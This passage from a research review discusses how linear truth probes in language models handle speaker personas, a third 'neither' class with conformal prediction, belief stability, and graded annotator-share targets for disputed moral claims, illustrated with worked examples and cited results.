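However, a general rotation of the truth direction would also have reduced accuracy on ordinary facts, so any change in geometry must mainly affect politically charged material. For historical characters, Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the truth probe on each model they had fine-tuned to speak in character. The new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original, and the results were nearly the same. Researchers could test the geometry explanation for political personas by training a new truth probe on ordinary facts with the persona in place. If only the geometry had changed, the new probe should give roughly the same verdicts on disputed claims as the original probe gave without a persona.

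The speaker explanation best fits the results on disputed claims. It is also compatible with a change in geometry, which may be how a model represents the speaker's view. For settled facts, the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to ignore instructions still separated true answers from a character's false ones, so the model's knowledge remained readable.

### A possible link to how truth directions form

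The co-occurrence account could explain why a truth probe would pick up the speaker's view, though none of these persona experiments tests this explanation. Political positions probably cluster in text, as true statements do, so a model could learn to represent a writer's outlook as well as a text's accuracy. On ordinary facts, accuracy and the writer's view nearly always coincide, so a probe trained only on these facts could combine the two.

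*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) set out a similar idea earlier, that models recognise truthful and untruthful kinds of writers. Researchers could test the link by training a small model on texts by two groups of writers who agree on most facts but disagree on a few. If the account is right, a probe trained on the shared facts should match the current writer's view on the disputed ones.

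### Naming the standpoint in the target

If a probe's output depends on who is speaking, the researcher has to specify whose view a target of 1 represents. The table compares two possible targets for the same training examples.

| Statement | Persona | Target for the facts | Target for the speaker's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | None | 1 | 1 |
| "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" | Someone who believes it | 0 | 1 |
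| "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" | Someone who rejects it | 0 | 0 |
| "Eating meat is wrong" | Vegan | No agreed target | 1 |
| "Eating meat is wrong" | Cattle farmer | No agreed target | 0 |

The two targets are the same for simple facts like the one about Paris, so a probe trained only on such facts could have learned either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) recommends adding examples where the candidate labels differ, which makes the choice of target explicit.

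Researchers have already trained probes for particular standpoints. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral 7B stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. They labeled the statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" true for Noor and false for an observer who knows everything.

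Zhu and colleagues trained separate linear probes for the observer's label and the character's label on the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Probes on many heads could predict the observer's label. For the character's label, probes on most heads were near chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. A single four-class probe, with one class for each combination of the two labels, also worked on some heads.

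The model also seems to use this information. Pushing its activations towards "true for the character, false for the observer" raised its accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%. Accuracy on questions about characters who knew the facts fell from 95% to 85%.

Researchers could also use the model's usual assistant persona as the standpoint. Von Klinski and colleagues define its default belief as the answer that the assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. For a moral claim, researchers could still check consistency but not correctness. The target would then be the assistant's opinion, including any political lean.

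Some datasets have an unstated standpoint built into their labels. In the dataset that Sturgeon and colleagues used to study harmful fine-tuning, "true" means either factually correct or morally good, so "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally wrong" gets the same label as "Paris is the capital city of France". Few people would object to that example, but the same rule would give no clear label to "Eating meat is wrong".

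Using a group's standpoint raises a further problem because its members can disagree. Noor's story establishes what she believes about the milk, but conservatives differ among themselves on abortion, and liberals on gun ownership. A label for "the conservative view" has to record either a typical member's answer or the share of the group that accepts the claim.

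## What does a third class, neither true nor false, add?

A two-class probe has to classify every statement as true or false, including statements about cities that don't exist. A third class, "neither", allows such statements to be labeled separately. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their three-class probes identified most "neither" statements, while two-class probes often misclassified them as true or false. All the "neither" statements were about invented entities, so they represent things a model doesn't know. The results therefore don't show how a probe would classify a moral claim made of familiar words.

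### Three assumptions behind two-class probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to three common assumptions about truth probes.

Treating truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one axis means that the support a model's stored knowledge gives to a claim is always 1 minus the support it gives to the negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead call a claim true for a model if support for the claim reaches a threshold, false if support for the negation reaches its own threshold, and neither if both fall short. This definition doesn't require a second axis. If both thresholds are 0.8, a claim with a probability of 0.5 is "neither" and sits in the middle of a single axis. Whether models put unknown claims there is an empirical question.

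Probes trained on human labels assume that those labels match what the model has learned. The earlier example of Bissau shows how the two can differ. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reduce this risk by choosing statements about facts that a model is fairly likely to have learned. For example, half of their 1,400 cities are the most populous in their source. But the labels "true" and "false" still come from databases, so their probes rely on this assumption too.

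A two-class probe's score can depend on which token it reads. In one test on Llama 3 8B, a false statement appeared inside a longer text that ended with a question. The probe gave 0.39 at the statement's full stop, which counts as "false", but 0.95 at the final question mark.

### How the three-class probe works

Their method is called sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It treats a statement as a bag of activations, one per token, and assumes that only a few of them carry the signal. It trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two. For the "is-true" probe, true statements are positive bags, and false and "neither" statements are negative bags. Training has three steps:

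1. **Fit a support vector machine to the bags.** Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. In a positive bag, only the average score has a target, because nobody has said which tokens matter. For a bag of n tokens the target is at least (2 − n)/n, the average if one token scored 1 and the rest scored −1. For eight tokens, this is −0.75.
2. **Relabel the tokens.** The fitted machine scores all tokens in the positive bags. A token stays positive if it is among the highest-scoring ones and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." All other tokens become negative.
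3. **Fit an ordinary support vector machine to the relabelled tokens**, ignoring which statement each came from.

The method relies on the researchers to mark the part of each training statement that completes it, but they don't need to mark that part in new text.

A softmax then combines the three probes. It rescales each probe's score to a number z and computes

p(class) = e^z(class) / (e^z(true) + e^z(false) + e^z(neither))

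If the rescaled scores are 2 for true, −1 for false and 1.5 for neither, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.03 and 0.37. The probabilities of "true" and "false" no longer have to add up to 1, so a probe can reject both a claim and its negation.

### Prediction sets

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad don't take the most probable class as the verdict. They use conformal prediction, which gives each statement a set of plausible labels. The method requires calibration statements, which have known labels but played no part in training. It measures how strange a label looks given the probe's output:

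strangeness = (1 − (probability of the label − highest other probability)) / 2

This is 0 if the probe is certain of the label and 1 if it is certain of a different one. The method first computes the strangeness of the correct label for every calibration statement. For a new statement, it tries each label in turn and keeps those for which

(1 + number of calibration statements at least as strange) / (1 + number of calibration statements) > 0.1

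Suppose the five highest strangeness values among 19 calibration statements are 0.70, 0.65, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The table shows how the rule applies to the statement with probabilities 0.60, 0.03 and 0.37.

| Label | Strangeness | Calibration statements at least as strange | Result | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.385 | 4 | 5/20 = 0.25 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.615 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | Yes |
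| False | 0.785 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | No |

The set contains two labels, so the probe abstains. It returns a verdict only when the set contains exactly one label, as it would for probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06. Abstaining is different from returning "neither", which is a verdict.

The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new statement comes from the same source as the calibration statements. Then the strangeness of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 values. The rule drops the correct label only if its strangeness ranks in the top two, which happens 2 times in 20.

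The guarantee holds on average across all the sets. If half of the sets contained every label, they would always be right, and the single-label sets could be wrong 20% of the time without violating the guarantee. It also concerns the labels in the dataset, which may differ from what the model represents internally. And it no longer holds if researchers calibrate a probe on claims about cities and apply it to moral claims.

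### Where two-class probes put unknown statements

The three datasets contain 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half of the statements are negated. True examples include "The city of Mâcon is located in France" and "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay." About 6,250 are "neither" statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A program generated the names in these statements by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, and the researchers removed any that appeared in databases, dictionaries or web searches.

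Conformal prediction gave two-class probes a way to recognise statements that are neither true nor false as well. A verdict counted as "neither" unless the prediction set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". This often failed. In Llama 3 8B, for example, a difference-in-means probe gave confident verdicts of "true" or "false" on most statements about invented cities.

Suppose, for example, that true statements have the activation (2, 0), false ones (−2, 0) and unknown ones (1.5, 3). A probe trained only on true and false statements uses the first number and ignores the second, so it scores unknown statements 1.5, close to the 2 it gives true ones. If unknown statements were instead at (0, 0), they would score 0, midway between the two classes, and the probe would abstain. Probes' failure to abstain on unknown statements is therefore evidence that these statements don't lie midway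 between true and false ones in the model's activations.

The success of three-class probes is weaker evidence for this, because a softmax can separate out a middle class using a single axis. If the rescaled scores are x for true, −x for false and 1 for neither, "neither" has the highest score whenever x is between −1 and 1.

The next table shows how well each probe transferred to the two datasets it wasn't trained on, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient and averaged over the 16 models. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 for guessing. The first three probes read the last token. The truth-and-polarity probe is the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from their two directions.

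| Probe | Classes in training | Trained on cities | Trained on medicines | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Truth and polarity | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, leaving out abstentions | 3 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 3 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The fourth row, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad emphasise, excludes the statements on which sAwMIL abstained. The support vector machine had to classify every statement, so the fair comparison is with the last row, where sAwMIL's lead is only 0.02 to 0.04. On held-out statements from the training dataset, the simpler support vector machine was slightly ahead, with averages of about 0.82 against 0.79 for medicines and 0.89 against 0.87 for words. Most of the improvement over two-class probes therefore comes from training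 on "neither" examples.

sAwMIL has a clearer advantage when the end of the claim is unknown. When the support vector machine took its verdict from the highest-scoring token anywhere in the sentence, its transfer scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.40. sAwMIL's scores, again without abstentions, stayed between 0.82 and 0.88.

The difference-in-means result probably understates what that method can do, because the version tested includes the covariance correction, which Marks and Tegmark recommend only for statements from the same source as the training data.

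Asking the models directly gave very uneven results. On cities, scores ranged from 0.00 for the base version of Mistral 7B to 0.82 for the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B. For that Qwen model, prompting beat the difference-in-means probe, which scored 0.73. On words, no model scored above 0.35. Models tended to overuse one answer, and the Qwen model overused "false".

### Are "true" and "false" opposite directions?

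Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the is-true and is-false directions were less than fully opposed. Their cosine similarity would be −1 if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. The paper also reports the effective rank of the pair, which is 1 if both directions lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the support vector machine. Under the usual definition, and for directions of equal length, these values correspond to cosines of about −0.5 and −0.8.

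They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. But the way they trained the probes could produce the same result, because each probe also has to separate its class from the "neither" statements. Suppose the three classes have average activations at the corners of an equilateral triangle: true at (1, 0), false at (−1, 0) and neither at (0, 1.73). The difference between each class and the average of the other two is

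is-true: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, −0.87)

is-false: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 0.87) = (−1.5, −0.87)

These directions have a cosine of −0.5, even though true and false statements differ along only one line and are equally far from the third class. If the "neither" average were at (0, 0), halfway between the other two, the cosine would be −1. The measured angles are therefore further evidence that unknown statements form a separate cluster, but they don't show that truth and falsehood are asymmetrical.

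Steering tests gave the third class little extra support. The researchers shifted the activation just before the end of a statement along a probe's direction and measured how much more the probability of the correct ending changed than that of a random ending. On a scale comparable across models, the strongest shift had an effect of 0.44 for sAwMIL's is-true direction, 0.41 for the truth-and-polarity probe, 0.33 for the support vector machine and 0.16 for difference in means. A two-class direction therefore did almost as well as sAwMIL's. The researchers didn't steer along the is-neither direction, so there is no evidence that the models use it.

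The is-neither probe might also be detecting unfamiliar names. It transfers from invented cities to invented medicines, so it isn't specific to geography, but a model has probably never seen either "Staakess" or "Alostat". Testing the probe on real but obscure names would help to show whether it detects unfamiliar names or statements that are neither true nor false.

### Moving statements from "neither" to "true"

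The boundary of a class depends on what researchers put in it. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters in 21 open models. It adds fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean," to the three datasets. These count as "neither" even when they are correct within the story, because the test concerns real-world truth.

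They first trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved either the invented or the fictional statements into the "true" class, retrained the probe and tested it on ordinary truths held out from training. If the first probe classified 200 of these as true and the second classified 10 of those 200 as not true, the retraction rate would be 5%.

The median rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. Moving invented statements often caused at least as many retractions as moving fictional ones, but the ranking varied between datasets. The groups also differed in size, and moving more statements could shift the boundary further. For cities, the two invented groups had 1,752 and 960 statements, while the fictional group had 700.

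In a parallel experiment, the researchers wrote prompts that placed 100 "neither" statements before a question asking whether an ordinary truth was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of truths that models accepted without these statements but not with them.

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
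| Invented, with names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

Dies and colleagues treat both experiments as tests of how stable a model's beliefs are, but only the prompts could have changed what the model represents. Retraining a probe changes only the labels, not the model's activations, so the low retraction rates show that the boundary around ordinary facts is robust to relabelling. The retracted truths were often ambiguous or borderline. One example placed Lima in the United States, which is true of the city in Ohio.

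The same procedure would be useful for moral claims, since a realist would label "Torturing for fun is wrong" true and an early expressivist would label it "neither". Moving such sentences between the two classes would show whether their labels affect how a probe classifies ordinary factual claims. Dies and colleagues list disputed claims among the cases their method could cover next.

### "Neither" as suspended judgement

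In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the third class a different meaning. They treat a verdict of "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgement, then ask how stable a belief is given everything else the model doesn't reject. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

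They define the stability of a belief P as

stability(P) = share of other statements x that the model doesn't reject for which Pr(P given x) > t

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as true. A three-class probe estimates Pr(P given x) from a sentence of the form "Given x, P." Suppose the model doesn't reject five other statements, the estimates of Pr(P given x) for them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and t is 0.5. Three of the five estimates exceed t, so the stability of P is 3/5 = 0.6.

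They measured this in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using the same three subjects. Average stability was highest for cities (median across models 0.88), followed by words (0.74) and medicines (0.71). A belief's probability alone predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability in different models, although the correlations were modest, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31.

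Stability also had some connection with behaviour. Dies and colleagues repeatedly challenged models in conversation about beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, which suggests that the measure reflects more than noise in the probe. One weakness is that a single borderline statement can set the threshold for a whole dataset.

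Suspended judgement poorly describes what early expressivists mean when they call a moral claim neither true nor false. Someone who condemns stealing has made up their mind, whether or not "Stealing is wrong" has a truth value. If a model firmly condemned stealing, a probe for suspended judgement should give that sentence a low score.

### Gaps that aren't ignorance

Sentences such as "the patients improved", said when three of five patients did, are a cleaner test because no facts are missing. In the tests by Nakshbandi and colleagues described earlier, models answered "neither" to both such a sentence and its negation in only 5% of scenarios on average.

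The models answered "neither" to 40% of the plain sentences but 8% of the negated ones. They answered "neither" to both the plain and the negated sentence in 5% of scenarios. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1%. Asking them to list each member of the group first raised it to 14%, but one model then made so many errors on ordinary sentences that the researchers excluded its results from pooled analyses.

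The models also called the plain sentence true more often when all but one member of the group had the property (25% of cases) than when about half did (9%). People do this too, so examples with evenly split groups are safer for training a probe.

Because these tests measured only answers, they don't show whether the models' activations distinguish gaps from falsehoods. To find out, researchers could train an is-neither probe on some gap sentences and test it on others with different subjects and verbs. They could also apply sAwMIL's existing is-neither probe to the gap sentences. If that probe responds to missing knowledge, it should give them low scores, because the text supplies all the relevant information.

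### A fair test for moral claims

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims among the statements that two-class probes force into "true" or "false", but their datasets contain none. Their probe's result for "Stealing is wrong" would therefore be hard to interpret. A low is-neither score might mean only that the words are familiar, and a high one might mean only that the sentence is unlike the training statements, which are all about cities, medicines or the meanings of words.

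A better test set would include several kinds of "neither" statement, along with true and false statements that resemble them. The table shows how an is-neither probe should respond, depending on whether it detects unfamiliar names, missing knowledge or a missing truth value.

| Statement | Unfamiliar names | Missing knowledge | Missing truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" | High | High | Disputed |
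| "Shakespeare sneezed on his tenth birthday" | Low | High | Low |
| "The patients improved" (three of five did) | Low | Low | High |
| "Most people think that stealing is wrong" | Low | Low | Low |
| "Stealing is wrong" | Low | Low if the model has a firm view | Depends on the metaethical position |

The entry for Staakess is disputed because philosophers disagree about whether sentences that refer to nonexistent things are false or neither true nor false. The statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used are therefore not even a clear case of a missing truth value.

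The moral part of the test set should contain claims that nearly everyone accepts, claims that nearly everyone rejects and claims that divide people, each with its negation. The test set also needs disputed factual claims, to rule out controversy as the explanation for the probe's results on moral claims. Factual uses of moral words would provide another control, as in "The answer 7 × 6 = 41 is wrong", which is true.

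Researchers should keep moral sentences out of the probe's training data. If they labelled them all "neither" and trained on them, the probe could succeed by detecting words such as "wrong" and "ought". It would then reproduce the researchers' choice of label without showing how the model represents moral claims. Training on gap sentences and unanswerable factual questions, with a separate label for each, would avoid this. Researchers could then use the probe to test whether the model represents moral claims like either of these kinds, or like ordinary truths and falsehoods.

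## What does a graded target add?

A third class can mark a claim as neither true nor false, but it doesn't record what share of people accept the claim. A graded target records this share as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for a claim that seven out of ten people accept, and the probe learns to estimate it. In ordinary text and image classifiers, training on shares brings the outputs closer to how annotators divide, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. No published truth probe appears to use graded targets for normative claims, so their value for probes is only inferred from these classifier results.

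### Four targets for one claim

Suppose ten people read "Eating meat is wrong" and seven accept it. The table shows four ways to turn their answers into training data, and the output a probe would learn from each if it could score this claim independently of all others.

| Target | Training data | Best output under cross-entropy or squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | One example with target 1 | 1 |
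| Separate votes | Seven examples with target 1 and three with target 0 | 0.7 |
| Share | One example with target 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flat 0.5 | One example with target 0.5, as for every other normative claim | 0.5 |

For the 70/30 split in the earlier table, average cross-entropy is 0.61 at an output of 0.7, 0.69 at 0.5 and 1.39 at 0.99. Squared error ranks the three outputs in the same order. A probe that fits the majority label and outputs 0.99 therefore predicts these people's answers worse than one that outputs 0.5.

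Researchers still use majority labels for moral questions that people often disagree about. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged which action was preferable in each of 100 dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32 to 0.36, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed far more (0.92) about what would be best for the person described. The study settled the disagreements by majority vote.

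### Separate votes and shares

Averaged over the ten votes, the cross-entropy is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probe's output. A single example with a target of 0.7 has exactly the same loss, so separate votes and the share are equivalent at every output, not just at the minimum. For squared error, the votes give (p − 0.7)² + 0.21 and the share gives (p − 0.7)². The extra 0.21 doesn't depend on the output, so the minimum and the slope are the same.

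Binary labels can therefore preserve disagreement unless they are collapsed into a majority label for each claim. Even one vote per claim can be enough. In the earlier example of many similar statements about meat, single labels split 70/30 taught the probe to output 0.7. If 70% of people accept each statement, majority labels from large groups would nearly all be 1.

A probe with more weights than training claims could instead fit each of those single votes separately. Using vote shares as targets reduces this problem. For a target of 0.7, the loss is lowest at a score of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and rises at higher scores, so making the weights ever larger doesn't keep lowering it. For unanimous claims it does, so the probe still needs regularisation.

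In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove the result for cross-entropy with any number of classes and test it on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by about 50 people. They trained an image network on 80% of the photographs and measured its average cross-entropy against the annotators' labels for the rest. The cross-entropy was 0.510 after training on vote shares and 0.505 after training on one randomly drawn vote per photograph, redrawn on each pass through the data. This difference was not statistically significant. Training on majority labels gave 0.728.

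Keeping the same drawn vote for 50 passes raised the figure to 0.669, most of the way to the majority result. A flexible network can probably memorise a vote that never changes, and a large probe trained on one vote per claim risks doing the same.

### Why the hinge loss is different

For any claim that more than half of people accept, including the seven-of-ten claim, the hinge loss of a support vector machine is lowest at a score of 1. Training on separate votes therefore leads to the same score as training on a majority label. The separate votes have a smaller effect on the probe's shared weights, however, because the three dissenting votes partly cancel the other seven.

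Using the share doesn't solve the problem. Weighting the losses for "true" and "false" by 0.7 and 0.3 gives the same formula as separate votes. The share can instead be converted to the hinge loss's scale, on which false is −1 and true is 1. A share of 0.7 then becomes 0.4, and the loss becomes max(0, 1 − 0.4s), where s is the score. This loss reaches zero only at a score of 2.5, whereas the loss for a claim unanimously labelled true reaches zero at 1. A graded target is meant to give the disputed claim the lower score.

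Platt scaling on the separate votes can recover the shares only to the extent that the support vector machine's scores already rise with them.

### Evidence from text and image classifiers

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to probing, *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They left existing text and image models unchanged and trained a small two-layer network on their representations, with either majority labels or annotators' shares as targets. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, to measure how far the outputs were from the annotators' shares. For the seven-of-ten claim, the divergence is 0 at an output of 0.7, 0.08 at 0.5 and 0.78 at 0.99.

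| Task | Annotators per item | Divergence with majority labels | Divergence with shares | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| How polite a text is | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| What a photograph shows | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions in the table average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the first task and barely changed on the other two. The uncertainty of the network trained on shares also matched annotators' disagreement more closely. On the first task, the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

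Results from fine-tuned language models are similar. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to detect sarcasm, offensiveness and positive or negative emotion. Three to six people had labelled each text. The table shows the average gap between the probabilities implied by a model's stated confidence and the share of annotators who chose each label.

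| Training | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Label, written rationale and confidence score | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Full method, which also rewards confidence close to the share | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The models trained only on majority labels often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 even when annotators disagreed. Adding rationales and confidence scores reduced accuracy by up to two percentage points, and the full method recovered the lost accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graded targets, because the majority-label models weren't trained to state their confidence and the others also learned from written rationales.

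The models transferred only part of what they learned about disagreement to other tasks. After full training on emotion, Qwen3's average gap on sarcasm was 0.30, compared with 0.42 before any training and 0.15 after training on sarcasm. A probe trained on shares for claims about abortion might likewise give poor estimates for claims about gun ownership.

In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) studied material closer to contested claims, training classifiers to detect whether a document supports or opposes a position on a controversial topic. With soft labels based on three annotators' answers, the better classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 57 to 62, and its average confidence fell from 57% to 49%. But the test set had only 139 documents, and the researchers had discarded documents on which all three annotators disagreed. In a second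 version labelled by language models, soft labels did not improve F1. The scores reported for that version match those of a classifier that gives every document the same answer, so it provides little evidence about soft labels.

Asking several people about each item can also correct mistakes in the original labels, and this correction could make shares look more useful than they are. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) controlled for this by collecting about six new annotations per digit image and comparing shares with majority labels from those same annotations. The new majority differed from the original label for about 3% of handwritten digits and 33% of computer-generated ambiguous ones. Shares improved accuracy somewhat, but their main benefit was better calibration on the difficult images.

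*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 14 training methods on six datasets. Separate annotations and soft labels performed best across the evaluation measures.

These results suggest, but don't establish, that shares would also help a truth probe. Fine-tuning can change a model's activations to represent disagreement, whereas a probe can only use what the activations already represent. Singh and colleagues left the underlying models unchanged, but their two-layer network can learn curved relationships that a linear probe can't. If the most disputed claims don't lie between the widely accepted and widely rejected ones along some direction, a linear probe can't learn the shares, however good its targets are.

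### The cost of a flat 0.5

Giving every normative claim a target of 0.5 requires no annotators, but it treats "Torturing for fun is wrong" and "Eating meat is wrong" as equally disputed. If 99 of 100 people accept the claim about torture, an output of 0.5 diverges from their answers by 0.64, about eight times as much as for the claim that seven of ten people accept. A claim and its negation also get the same target, so training pushes the probe to give both the same output, regardless of which one people accept.

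Label smoothing, the nearest tested equivalent, makes every target less certain by the same amount. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared it with using the share of 100 annotators who chose each answer, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The strongest smoothing set the target at 0.67 for the majority answer and 0.17 for each of the other two. The table gives the divergence from the annotators' shares for each third of the test items, grouped by how much the annotators disagreed.

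| Training target | Least disputed third | Middle third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Share | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |
| Strongest smoothing | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |

Smoothing did slightly better than shares on the most disputed items but more than doubled the divergence on the least disputed ones. It also didn't help the model learn which items people disagreed about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with shares, but between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, about the same as with majority labels. A flat 0.5 would discard even more information than smoothing, which preserves the majority answer.

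A graded target could also make a probe less reliable on facts. Suppose widely accepted moral claims have the same activations as true factual claims, and a training set contains equal numbers of each. If the targets are 0.5 for the moral claims and 1 for the factual ones, the probe's best output for both is 0.75. If moral and factual claims instead differ along separate directions, the probe can fit both targets by ignoring the moral direction.

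A researcher who thinks moral claims have no truth value might label them 0.5 to avoid calling them true or false. The "neither" class in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-class probe expresses this view more clearly, because 0.5 can look like an even split of opinion.

### Does logic favour one half?

There is also a logical argument for allowing values between 0 and 1, based on sentences that refer to their own truth, such as "This sentence is not true." If that sentence is true, then it isn't true, and if it isn't true, then it is, so neither 0 nor 1 can be the correct output.

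Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, explains how an intermediate truth value avoids the liar paradox. Negation turns a truth value x into 1 − x. The liar sentence asserts its own negation, so its value must satisfy x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2. This value is called a fixed point because negation leaves it unchanged.

A graded target doesn't make a universal truth probe possible, because the paradox returns with "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5." The sentence is true and should score 1 if its score is below 0.5, and otherwise it is false and should score 0. A fixed point, meaning a score that matches the sentence's value, always exists if that value changes continuously with the score, but this sentence's value jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5. Avoiding the paradox would require excluding sentences that make such exact claims about their own scores, and the probe would then no longer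 be universal.

Jansma also trained a simple probe on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly but gave scattered scores to paradoxical ones. A sigmoid output always lies between 0 and 1, but ordinary training does not make it satisfy the equation x = 1 − x for paradoxical sentences.

The argument doesn't support giving every moral claim a value of 0.5. "Eating meat is wrong" doesn't refer to its own truth, and assigning 0.7 to the claim and 0.3 to its negation is just as consistent as assigning 0.5 to both.

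### Whose opinion is the share?

If 40% of respondents accept that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election, a target of 0.4 measures their opinion, not whether the fraud occurred. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the share who give each answer is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. This is plausible for politeness, which depends on how people take a remark. A moral realist would reject it for "Eating meat is wrong", because on that view some of the annotators are mistaken. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) more cautiously uses the annotators' majority label on ethical judgements as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth.

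If the training set mixes factual labels with the share of people who accept each moral claim, a probe could also fit the whole set by tracking popular acceptance instead of truth. For example, nearly everyone accepts that Paris is in France, so the target for that claim is about 1 under either reading. Tests on common misconceptions would reveal whether the probe is tracking acceptance.

The share also depends on who answers, even when the claim and its activation stay the same. Suppose everyone in one group accepts a claim and 40% of another group does. The share is 0.7 if the sample has equal numbers from each group, 0.52 if the first group makes up a fifth of the sample, and 0.88 if it makes up four fifths.

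One solution is to give each group its own target. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts annotators into clusters by how often they agree and trains a model to predict each cluster's labels. This worked better than predicting either the overall majority or every annotator separately. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes another common approach, which is to give more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. Researchers can estimate reliability on photographs from images with known answers, but for moral claims they would have to either decide first which answers are right or count people as unreliable for disagreeing with the majority.

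Even a representative sample has to be large enough. If half of a population accepts a claim, there is a 17% chance that at least seven of ten randomly chosen people will accept it. In Kohli's experiments, three annotators per item gave 81% of the improvement in divergence that 100 annotators gave, but only 51% of the improvement in identifying disputed items. Twenty annotators gave 94% and 89%. The pattern was similar on conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe.

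Pavlovic and colleagues let their annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit, and in one version counted "unsure" as half a "yes". If moral claims were scored this way, a target of 0.5 could come from ten people who can't decide or from five firm supporters and five firm opponents. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by using the share of people who are unsure as a separate target.

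### Testing graded targets on a truth probe

Recent probes for moral content mostly use binary labels. Reblitz-Richardson and Kozlowski et al. both trained theirs with cross-entropy, so they could have used shares as labels without changing the form of the probe.

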